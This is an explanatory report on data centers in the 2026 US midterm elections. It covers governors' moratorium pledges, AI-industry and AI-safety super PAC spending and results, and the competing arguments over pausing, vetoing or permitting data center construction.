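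Acton won by 52.6 to 44.1 percent. Even without new legislation, she will have some influence over the industry because Ohio's governor appoints the five members of the commission that sets utility rates (Henry, 2026, *Candidates highlight data center plans. Next Ohio governor will select regulators*).

### Georgia, South Carolina and Michigan

By early September, Georgia's race for governor had drawn more spending on ads that mentioned data centers than any other contest in the country, with $12.8 million across nine ads, according to MPR News (2026). Six of the nine opposed Burt Jones, the Republican lieutenant governor, and some used data centers to suggest that he was corrupt. Jones lost the Republican runoff in June to Rick Jackson, a healthcare billionaire. So most of the ads, though not necessarily most of the money, were part of the contest for the Republican nomination.

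The Democratic nominee, former Atlanta mayor Keisha Lance Bottoms, called for a statewide pause on data center construction. She won in November, taking an office that Republicans had held since 2003.

Democrats also took control of Georgia's five-member Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996, keeping the two seats they won in 2025 and adding a third (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The change may affect data centers in Georgia as much as the governor's race does, because the commission helps decide who pays for new power plants.

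In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews ran ads against Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, about "Data Center Darline". Andrews portrayed Graham as a Trump puppet who cared more about promoting the president's data center than about lowering the cost of living. Graham was one of the cycle's largest recipients of money from the AI industry. Andrews won, in what Newsweek called one of the most shocking Senate results of the night.

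Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won Michigan's open Senate seat, also connected data centers to the cost of living. One of his last campaign stops was in Ypsilanti Township, where residents were fighting a data center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons lab. He told local reporters that he supported a moratorium there and wanted the federal government to regulate the industry.

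### Governors who promised a pause

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, checked the public positions of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races had been called by November 4. Twelve supported a ban or moratorium on data centers. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that these were 50 percent of the winning Democrats and 8 percent of the winning Republicans, which works out to 11 Democrats and one Republican.

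The table gives the promises of five governors-elect, along with New York's existing halt.

| State | Governor or governor-elect | Promise or policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Gina Hinojosa (D) | Halt approvals until a legislative session "that puts Texans first" | Doan and colleagues |
| Ohio | Amy Acton (D) | "Conditional moratorium", with terms on utility costs, union labor, openness, the environment, local needs and jobs | Skolnick |
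| Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms (D) | Pause construction across the state | Ruddock |
| Maine | Hannah Pingree (D) | Pause construction across the state | Ruddock |
| Wisconsin | David Crowley (D) | Support a moratorium and abolish the sales-tax exemption | ABC News |
| New York | Kathy Hochul (D) | One-year halt on new hyperscale data centers, ordered in July 2026 | Long and Webb |

When Hochul ordered New York's halt, AI advocates worried that it would embolden Democrats in other states (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). New York's halt is the only one in the table with a fixed length. In Texas and Ohio, the halt could last a few months or years, depending on what lawmakers or developers do. Pingree's position differs from that of Maine's outgoing governor, Janet Mills, who vetoed a temporary halt in April.

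Crowley's promise is probably the least firm. Fortune (2026) reported that he began the campaign opposed to any moratorium and narrowly won the Democratic primary against a candidate who had made a one-year moratorium a centerpiece of her campaign. During the general election, his Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line, and he came out for a moratorium. Two days after winning, he told the Associated Press that he was discussing what to propose. The ideas reported from that interview did not include a moratorium, but did include more disclosure of water and energy use, community support before a project goes ahead, and protection for ratepayers and taxpayers.

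Kansas and Alaska were still counting votes on November 5. Ruddock expected both to elect governors who had called for moratoriums on data centers until their states had rules for them.

### Which party was against data centers

Democrats ran against data centers more often than Republicans did, and more of them wanted construction stopped. Data Center Watch found that 23 percent of winning Democratic candidates for Congress supported a ban or moratorium, compared with 3 percent of winning Republicans. Most winners in both chambers, and 62 percent overall, favored regulation or allowing construction with conditions. That category can include candidates who want many data centers built.

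Republicans in competitive states also moved away from the industry during 2026. Abbott, Husted, Paxton and Ramaswamy all ended the campaign with tougher positions than they or their party had started with. In 2025, Ohio's outgoing Republican governor, Mike DeWine, vetoed an attempt by Republican legislators to end the state's tax break for data centers, but in May 2026 he told state officials to stop considering new requests for it. In the governor's races in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Florida, both parties were running television ads about data centers by August.

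Some Democrats who had courted the industry also had to adjust. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania stepped up his criticism of data centers before winning re-election. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker halted new sales-tax exemptions until legislators imposed tougher standards. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, proposed new regulations in September but not a pause, according to *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026).

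Trump kept supporting data centers. He criticized Hochul's halt, and in August he called Abbott's pause "a mistake", saying that data centers could be "bigger than oil" for Texas. He acknowledged that communities differ, but argued that a town that wants a data center stands to gain a lot of money. The Texas Tribune reported that Abbott's office replied that the state needed the pause because fewer than 10 percent of data centers had answered its requests for information on their power and water use. Also in August, Trump posted that a community had no reason not to want data centers unless it wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

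Some candidates who favored data centers won, mostly in congressional races and mostly as Republicans. Newsweek rated every sitting member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. By Newsweek's count the day after the election, 15 of the more than 200 House Republicans had lost their seats. Some of the others were retiring and some races were undecided, but many members with favorable records on data centers must have been reelected.

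Open enthusiasm for data centers was much rarer among governors. Of the 34 winners in Data Center Watch's count, 32 had publicly supported some form of regulation or restriction.

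## Money spent by AI industry and AI safety groups

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Of the two largest networks of these groups, Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national framework for AI that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Most of Leading the Future's money came from two investors and the president of OpenAI. Public First's best-known backer was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

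Nearly a third of the $79 million went to one Democratic primary in New York City, where the two networks spent about $23 million for and against the same candidate.

Donors gave the groups much more than the groups spent on federal races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in contributions from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides. Some of that money went to state races or to nonprofits, and some was still unspent on election day.

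### Leading the Future and Meta

*AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that the super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investor Ron Conway and others. Federal filings suggest that much of that money had been pledged but not yet paid. *Leading the Future*, Citation Needed's compilation of the filings, shows that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by the launch. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them in September, and Conway gave $500,000 in October. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026. These five people account for $75.5 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs reported raising.

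The network announced a higher total in April, saying that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Outsiders can't check the difference between the two totals because one affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Leading the Future funded a super PAC for each party: Think Big, which spent $18.5 million on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spent $16.3 million on Republican ones. A newer offshoot, Building the Future, was set up to support candidates who favored data centers. It started running ads in mid-October and spent $2.5 million. In all, the network spent $37.3 million on 50 federal races. It also funded a group supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, WYSU reported.

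By the fall, Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million donation to the network after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and an aide to Conway said that Conway regretted giving at all (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The network reported no new donations from July through September. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million. It had roughly that much at the end of September and spent several million dollars afterward, so the true figure is probably lower unless new donations came in.

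Meta set up its own groups to focus on state governments. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists Forge the Future, for state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, for Illinois. Meta's groups had spent only $1.9 million as of around June. Two others, American Tech Excellence ($45 million) and META California ($20 million), were inactive.

### Public First and its donors

Public First has the same structure as its rival. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a lead super PAC, also called Public First, collects donations and passes them on. A nonprofit, Public First Action, sits above all three. It said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

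Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others set AI policy. In late July, Reuters reported a $20 million donation from Anthropic. This appears to be a second donation, since the company had given nothing more by the end of June. Citation Needed's *Public First* calls Anthropic the network's chief funder and notes that critics think the company is promoting rules that would help its own business.

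But the terms of Anthropic's February gift to Public First Action bar the nonprofit from using it to "influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The three super PACs had raised about $29.7 million by September 30, excluding transfers among themselves, according to filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. About $24 million of that came from Public First Action. If the nonprofit kept to the terms of the gift, Anthropic's money did not directly pay for the campaign ads, and most of the money behind them came from donors whose names the public doesn't know. The gift could still have helped indirectly by covering the nonprofit's other costs, which would free up other donations for elections.

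Most people who gave to the super PACs under their own names work at AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Among Anthropic's employees, Peter Lofgren gave about $1 million, Jan Leike about $600,000 and Shauna Kravec about $500,000. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000, according to Transformer.

By December 1, the network had reported spending $26.4 million on federal races: $18.5 million through the Democratic arm and $7.9 million through the Republican one. It also gave at least $3 million to a separate super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California Democrat who has long worked on AI safety.

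Smaller groups on the same side appeared later in the campaign. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent most of its money against candidates Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, announced $4 million in spending. It put $2.5 million into ads against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026).

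### The New York primary

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of its spending on federal races. Public First spent $15 million to support him, more than half of its total.

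Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, so Leading the Future nominally won and Public First lost. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and by October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The industry's money may have helped keep Bores out of Congress, but the nomination still went to an advocate of regulation. Leading the Future could still have benefited if the result made other legislators afraid to write bills like the RAISE Act. Public First's $15 million works against that effect, because it showed those legislators that someone might defend them.

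### Why win rates mislead

A group can get a high win rate by giving to candidates who would win anyway. If it backs 20 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning, 19 or 20 of them will usually win, even if its money makes no difference.

Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman pointed to wins in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

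Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Between mid-September and mid-October, it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. That is hard to explain as an attempt to prevent AI regulation, but a group might do it to stay on good terms with someone who will be in Congress anyway. In Oklahoma's Senate race, both networks supported the Republican Kevin Hern, Public First with $808,341 and Leading the Future with $473,518, according to Transformer. His result therefore counts toward both networks' records, even though they disagree about what Congress should do.

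In a district that one party always wins, that party's primary effectively decides who gets the seat, so a candidate who looks like a safe bet in November may have been a risky one in March. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, who won the Republican nomination for an open House seat in Texas. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two big networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, most of it in races where the outcome was in doubt. Only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

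The table shows each group's spending and its results in some primaries and in competitive November races. A November race counts as competitive here if it appears in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which covers the contests called by the morning after the election. The table marks cases where a group spent only in the primary.

| Group | Raised | Spent on federal races | Primaries | Competitive races in November | Source |
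|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8M | $37.3M | Opposed Bores (lost); backed Graham, Buckhout and Gober (won) | Graham lost; Buckhout lost (primary spending only) | Citation Needed, White |
| Public First | $29.7M by September 30 | $26.4M | Backed Bores (lost), Marques and Ricketts (won) | Opposed Evans (lost); Marques lost and Ricketts won (primary spending only) | Transformer, White |
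| Tomorrow Together | — | $4M announced | — | Opposed Husted and Marshall (both lost) | Gold, Hashim and Irwin |
| Guardrails Alliance | At least $1.65M | At least $1.2M by mid-October | — | Opposed Buckhout (lost) | Hashim and Irwin, White |
| Alliance for a Better Future | — | About $2.1M on four Senate races | — | Backed Collins, Hinson, Marshall and Rogers (all lost) | White |

Darline Graham was the Republican senator in South Carolina. Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Gabe Evans in Colorado ran for the House. Pete Ricketts is a Republican senator from Nebraska. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside both networks.

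By these results, the safety groups did better in November. Every candidate they opposed in a competitive race lost. But all of those candidates were Republicans, and Republicans lost nearly every close race that year. The Republican lost nine of the ten competitive November races in the table, regardless of which kind of AI group had supported or opposed them. A group that chose sides by party alone and opposed all ten Republicans would therefore have been on the winning side in nine races. Marques, the Republican Public First supported in Alabama, lost in a district that had been redrawn to favor his party.

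The sums were also small compared with other spending in the same races. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from beating Husted in Ohio. Tomorrow Together's ads there cost at most $2.5 million, so they are unlikely to have decided the race.

### South Carolina

South Carolina's Senate race was Leading the Future's largest investment in a competitive general election, Stan reported. The network spent a total of $5.2 million, via American Mission and Building the Future, to support Graham through a primary runoff and then the general election. Early reports gave lower totals, from $4.1 million to $4.8 million, probably because some filings came in later. In North Carolina, the network had also helped Buckhout, but only to win her primary.

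Graham lost to Annie Andrews, the Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", despite Leading the Future's support. The race was the best single test of the network's power in November, but it was only one race, and a Republican could lose a close Senate race in 2026 for ordinary reasons. The network's money may even have hurt Graham by making Andrews's attack more believable, though nobody has shown that it did.

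The network stayed out of some races even though it had millions of dollars available, dozens of close contests to choose from, and donors who cared a lot about who would control Congress. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the AI groups had held back because they realized how unpopular the technology had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group that criticizes corporate election spending, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Donors had pulled out partly because of the backlash, so the network may also have been short of willing donors and wanted to save its remaining money for 2028.

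### What the ads talked about

Many of the groups' ads did not mention AI, and neither did the groups' names. A voter who saw one of these ads from Think Big, American Mission, Jobs and Democracy PAC or Defending Our Values would have had to look up the group to learn that its backers cared about AI policy. A candidate's win after ads on other subjects is little evidence of whether voters share the sponsor's views on AI.

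Some ads mentioned AI. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI but warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". The group supported Senator Marshall, who lost, but it spent only $81,000 there, too little to tell whether the message was ineffective.

In May, the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had illegally hidden which firms were producing their ads and messages. The center said each group had done this by sending more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware corporations, registered on the same day, whose official addresses were mail centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

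### How the two sides described the result

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. That fairly describes Leading the Future's results in November, but Bores, the candidate Public First spent the most to support, had lost in June.

People close to the industry's effort had sounded discouraged before anyone voted. Conway had expressed regrets, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim and Irwin expected Leading the Future to regroup for 2028 with a more partisan plan. They also thought voters would no longer accept the position it had backed, which was to block state AI laws without replacing them with an equivalent federal standard. Their publication is not a neutral observer here, since its reporting on Brockman's donations reportedly contributed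 to the staff backlash that made him withdraw the $25 million.

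## The case for stopping or pausing data centers

In the summer of 2026, conservative farmers and the state chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, filled the firehouse in Murdock, Nebraska, a village of about 275 people, to share their worries about data centers. Labor leaders were on the other side. *Polarized America united around one issue* (Weissert and Montoya Bryan, 2026) describes similar opposition across party lines from Wyoming to Pennsylvania.

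People in these alliances often have different complaints. Many want to protect the place where they live. Others object to secret negotiations, tax breaks or pollution in Black neighborhoods, and a smaller group wants to slow down AI itself. A remedy that satisfies one group may do nothing for another.

### What residents fear losing

Judy Stroy, a fifth-generation farmer near Murdock, worries about how much ground is "getting gobbled up every year". Residents say developers sometimes offer $40,000 an acre or more for land that typically sells for $10,000, and Stroy conceded that such an offer would be hard to turn down. Farmers who sell at that price do well, but neighbors who want to keep farming and young people trying to start face higher land prices and get nothing in return.

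About 50 farms and organizations, including Farm Aid and the National Family Farm Coalition, signed the *Open Letter on Data Centers from Farmers, Ranchers, Farm and Rural Organizations* (2026), which argues that data centers put extra pressure on farmers who were already struggling. The letter also warns about water and electricity bills, and asks officials to halt approvals and construction until adequate rules are in place. It notes that more than 140,000 farms closed between 2017 and 2022. Data centers can't explain much of that, because the AI building boom had barely begun by 2022, but the letter's narrower claim about extra pressure is more convincing.

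In Tucson, Arizona, the main worry was water. The developer Beale Infrastructure had said it would not build the Project Blue data center unless the city annexed the land, which would have let the project use city water. The local Democratic Socialists of America chapter fought the plan alongside other groups and thousands of residents. A thousand people came to one public meeting in the summer of 2025, and the city council voted unanimously against annexation, according to Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026). In southern New Mexico, Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer whose family grows pecans, ran for the county commission as a Republican partly because of Project Jupiter. If farmers have to fight over the last of the water, she said, "those big companies are going to win."

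Residents also complain about noise, light and dirty air. At a meeting in Tyler, in conservative East Texas, people said they were living in a "gas cloud" so that data centers could have enough electricity. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* describes noise that causes headaches and insomnia, and lighting that keeps the nights from getting dark.

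Some residents disagree about data centers with politicians they otherwise support. Brian Ingram, a Trump voter who lives near a proposed data center in Sand Springs, Oklahoma, knew that the president and the state's Republican governor wanted data centers, but he told a reporter that "this affects us". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the sign on his lawn said "Jesus Was Born on Ag Land".

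### Secret deals and tax breaks

David Axelrod, Barack Obama's former chief strategist, told an insurers' meeting that data centers had been a winning issue because people feel "this is being done to them, and not with them", Hemenway reported. Axelrod accepts that AI needs data centers. If his explanation is right, some opponents might have accepted a project they had a say in.

Nondisclosure agreements, which Amy Acton promised to end in Ohio, bind local officials to secrecy. *'Community Benefits' from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* (LeRoy 2026) reports that 25 of 31 Virginia communities with data centers had signed one. Developers have ordinary business reasons for secrecy, since landowners will ask for more if they know that a rich technology company is buying. But residents can't judge a company's record or promises if they don't know which company it is. *Everybody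 Hates Data Centers*, published by In These Times, reports that members of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation and their neighbors in western New York were in that position.

After Danielle Fletcher learned of plans for a data center across the street from her home in rural southern Ohio, she kept asking her township trustees for information and a moratorium, according to WYSU's *Ohio towns are pushing back against data centers* (2026). Emily Harper, an organizer of the proposed Ohio constitutional amendment, said local projects had been "cloaked in secrecy".

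Greg LeRoy directs Good Jobs First, which tracks public subsidies to companies. He objects that states exempt data centers from sales tax and recover only part of the lost revenue, while many localities also cut property taxes that would have paid for schools. He also told Maryland legislators that the internet giants building data centers don't need the help. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the officials who were closing their schools give billions to data centers.

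LeRoy wants states to repeal the exemptions and make data centers pay full property taxes and the cost of the new power they need. He would also ban nondisclosure agreements and require 90 days' notice of each project, naming its eventual user, and at least three public hearings. He thinks that with these and other protections, a hyperscale data center could stop damaging state budgets and local life. These measures would not satisfy someone who objects to losing farmland.

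### Pollution in Black communities

Mahoney traces much of the current opposition to a fight over Elon Musk's xAI facility in Memphis, Tennessee. Black-led groups there, including Young, Gifted & Green and Memphis Community Against Pollution, objected to its emissions and to how little public oversight there was. Hyperscale data centers usually keep large diesel generators for power failures, which operators have to run periodically as a test. Some newer projects plan to generate all their own power on site, which would produce emissions all the time.

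Environmental justice groups see this as part of an old pattern in which polluting industry goes into Black neighborhoods and people elsewhere get most of the benefit. They want cleaner air and a say in whether a polluting facility gets built at all.

The NAACP (2026), the civil rights organization, applauded Baltimore's one-year moratorium in May. In August, its West Virginia branch unanimously demanded an immediate moratorium on large data centers and the small private grids that power them, according to Black By God's *WV NAACP demands moratorium on data centers, microgrids; Opposes HB 2014* (2026). The branch also opposed a state law that, in its view, strips communities of the right to govern themselves. The national organization's campaign, *Stop Dirty Data Centers*, leaves more room for construction, asking supporters to halt harmful data centers "and/or to build cleaner alternatives".

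### Slowing AI itself

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop data centers partly because AI companies can't grow without them. Sanders said Congress was far behind in understanding AI and a few billionaires should not decide how it affects the economy and democracy (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

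Sanders's March bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop both construction and upgrades of data centers. Congress would first have to guarantee that the federal government approves AI products before their release and that workers share in the economic gains. It would also have to guarantee that future data centers do not raise consumers' bills or receive subsidies, and that affected communities can reject them. The halt would end only when Congress expressly ended it. Because companies could otherwise build abroad, the bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

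Some on the left see a pause mainly as a way to force democratic control over AI. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls a moratorium the only leverage people have to do so.

On the right, Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, a conservative group that organized nationwide protests against data centers on July 18. Kremer, who helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, has warned that AI "could wipe us off the face of the planet". But the group's *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked* opposes a national moratorium and defends each community's right to protect itself. In May, Kremer and other conservatives also thanked Trump for considering an order to vet potentially dangerous frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. She and Sanders therefore both favor government checks on AI before release, though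 they disagree about stopping construction.

Critics call Humans First "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, helped create the group and lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. (Transformer's main funder has also supported the center.) But at a July 18 protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people with varied politics. Those interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They wanted to stop a data center in their area, and the group had given them an occasion to protest.

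### A ban, a pause or a vote

A permanent ban suits people who would oppose a large data center nearby even if it paid full taxes and had an open hearing, since neither would restore the farmland it replaced. Conserve Ohio's proposed amendment would impose such a ban. After it missed the 2026 ballot, volunteers began writing bans into city charters in places such as Sunbury, Matter News reported.

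A pause makes more sense for people who think rules could fix the problem. The farm groups asked for one, and so did the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) announced the largest alliance, the Stop Data Centers Coalition, in which more than 500 health, faith, environmental, labor and community organizations support a national halt. Its slogan, "No New Data Centers", suggests a permanent halt, but the coalition has backed bills for temporary pauses while governments write protections.

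A pause can also end without accomplishing much. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that governments need to use that time to gather data, make projects more transparent and work with residents and companies.

Requiring voter approval addresses the complaint that nobody asked the residents. Marc Dann, a Democratic former attorney general of Ohio who represents a group called Data Center Resistance, defends referendums as a constitutional right. But voters could still approve a data center over the objections of people who fear AI or live across the road from the site.

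### The argument for a local veto

The case for letting residents refuse a data center has four steps:

1. The costs fall mainly on people who live nearby.
2. Most of the gains go to companies and AI users elsewhere.
3. The ordinary approval process gives too little weight to residents' losses.
4. Residents should therefore be able to veto a project.

Critics dispute every step of this argument. *Time for an 18-Month Moratorium on Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, calls most of the alleged harms either overblown or manageable under existing regulation. For example, pollution law already covers data center discharges into rivers, and the leading developers have promised to pay for their own power. These points respond to worries about water and electricity bills, but the article does not discuss noise or lost farmland.

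Supporters of a halt acknowledge a problem with giving the host town a veto. The AI Now Institute points out that when a data center connects to the grid, bills can rise for customers across the utility's service area. The veto gives customers outside the town no vote.

Chris Clark, head of the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, says a data center under construction where he lives will generate more property tax value than all the county's residents combined, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). LeRoy argues that tax breaks often give much of the money back. Whether a town gains therefore depends a lot on its deal, and even a deal that benefits the landowner and the school district can leave the people next door worse off.

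The evidence for the claim about ordinary approval is mixed. Ohio residents can't force a referendum on an ordinance that a council has properly passed as an emergency measure. One village used an emergency declaration for an agreement with EdgeConneX, the developer in the Ashville dispute, and in August the state supreme court unanimously found the village's reasons insufficient, according to WYSU's *Ohio Supreme Court rules on potential vote on two data centers* (2026). That case supports the opponents, but Tucson's council listened to residents, as did Pittsylvania County, Virginia, which refused to rezone land for the developer Balico in April 2025.

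The Virginia residents had months to organize, and help from environmental lawyers and Harvard researchers. They won, but Balico still owned the land and could apply again in the spring of 2026. "We won the battle, but not the war," one resident told Grist. Because a developer can keep trying, residents have to win every time. I think this is a stronger argument for a veto than the claim that officials never listen.

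The most common objection to the veto is that it only moves a project to another town. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, complains that Americans want their country to win the AI race but want the equipment in someone else's town. Just after Montgomery County, Maryland, passed an 18-month moratorium, ITIF joked that its residents should give up AI for the same period.

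Projects that meet local resistance do sometimes move. The AI Now Institute cites one that went from Memphis across the state line to Mississippi, where it still affected the same people's air and water. How much a move matters depends on the complaint. Moving a project 30 miles solves the problem of noise or lost farmland for the residents who objected, though it may create the same problem for others. If they objected to higher electricity bills, a move within the same utility's territory may change nothing. People who want to slow AI gain little, since the data center can do the same computing in the next county. Environmental justice groups have a further reason to worry, because a project that an organized town rejects may end up in a place with weaker protections and fewer lawyers.

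The AI Now Institute concludes that the country needs a pause on data centers. But this would also stop towns that want one, such as Jay, Maine, the former mill town whose project led Governor Mills to veto a statewide halt. The Washington Examiner's *Luddites are winning the data center debate* accepts that a community should be able to refuse a data center, even for imagined reasons, but argues that governors and Congress should not stop a community that wants one. Anyone who defends a pause on grounds of local control has to answer this objection. The best answer is probably that pollution and power costs cross town lines, but that is also a reason not to leave the decision to one town's voters.

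ITIF also warns that hundreds of local bans could add up to a national limit on AI while China keeps building. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that bans only move projects to other counties, where they still get built. Both could be true if early bans push projects elsewhere and later ones leave few good sites, which people who want to slow AI would count as a success.

Another objection to bans is that they would also stop data centers that residents might accept. This objection applies much less to votes on individual projects. A commentary in the Washington Examiner compares two data centers in North Dakota. In Williston, Atlas Power built 800 feet from homes and ignored residents until the county commission voted to cut off its power. In Ellendale, Applied Digital, the company now building in Harwood, chose a remote site and held open town meetings before construction. A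 ban would have stopped both projects, while separate votes would have let residents reject the one in Williston and accept the one in Ellendale.

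## The case for building data centers, freely or on conditions

People who want data centers built disagree about how much a developer should have to do first. President Trump and some libertarian writers want few limits. Most of the candidates who won in November accept that developers should meet some conditions, and the biggest technology companies publicly accept this too.

### The argument for few limits

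In August, Trump said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a big data center, because the jobs and tax payments were "enormous", Levy reported. But he admitted that data centers needed "a little public relations help". His administration also wants to turn Cold War uranium enrichment plants into complexes that combine data centers with power plants.

The building trades unions care most about the jobs. Their leaders say membership is growing faster than they have ever seen, and technology companies are putting millions of dollars into training programs. At crowded council meetings, union members often answer residents' complaints, which company executives rarely do. Opponents reply that construction jobs end when the building is finished. That matters to a town hoping for permanent work, but an electrician who finishes one data center can move on to the next, so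 the boom could keep union members employed for years. A union can therefore accept one town's refusal and still fight hard against a statewide pause.

The national security argument is that the United States may lose its lead over China in AI, a technology with economic and military uses, if it can't supply enough electricity. Better AI takes more computing, which takes more electricity. OpenAI (2025) told the White House's science office that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51 (a gigawatt is 1,000 MW). But when a town refuses a data center, the electricity the data center would have used can often run another one elsewhere, so refusals do the most damage when they block sites with spare power or strong grid connections. The China argument is thus a better reason to build power plants and transmission lines than to overrule any one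 town, though it counts against a long national halt.

Property rights are another reason to let people build. At the prices developers have offered near Murdock, Nebraska, a ban could cost a farmer with 500 acres $15 million. Developers have money at stake too. Hill County, Texas, approved a moratorium in May 2026 and rescinded it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million, The Texas Tribune reported. The reversal is weak evidence that the moratorium was illegal, since a rural county may be unable to risk $100 million even if it expects to win.

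But the neighbors own property too, and noise or a failing well lowers its value. Many developers also need a rezoning, as in Wilmington, which changes the rules that applied when the neighbors bought their homes. And the right to build on one's own land does not entitle a developer to a tax break.

ITIF warned about the national cost of many local vetoes. As an invented example, suppose a data center is worth $150 million a year to AI users and shareholders around the country, and costs each of its 1,000 nearest neighbors $20,000 a year, or $20 million in total. The country gains if the company builds it, but the neighbors would vote it down, and if every town did the same, nobody would get the benefit. With a gap that large, the developer could pay the neighbors twice what they lose and still have $110 million left, so the example supports paying the neighbors as much as it supports overruling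 them.

Christian Britschgi of the libertarian magazine Reason thinks Trump is right about the benefits of data centers and calls the reaction against them a "moral panic". The term may fit some of the fear, since few opponents live near a data center. But Britschgi also says voters worry most about electricity prices, and whether data centers raise those prices is a question of fact.

The argument for few limits does not really address the burden on people who live near a data center, since the tax revenue doesn't go to them. Supporters could respond by requiring developers to compensate these neighbors, but that would be a condition on building.

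### What Abbott asked of developers

Karl Rove, the Republican strategist, thinks Greg Abbott found the right conditions when he suspended approvals in Texas. Rove said developers had to show plans for water, power and sharing capacity, which probably means helping the grid when electricity is short. They also had to win local agreement on the site and pay property taxes without incentives. Rove told the insurers' meeting that the industry's "big boys" would "say yes to every one of those", and the states that worked this out would gain a huge economic driver, according to Hemenway.

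Abbott's August 3 order required less than that. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists what regulators had to find out about each project before it could connect to the grid.
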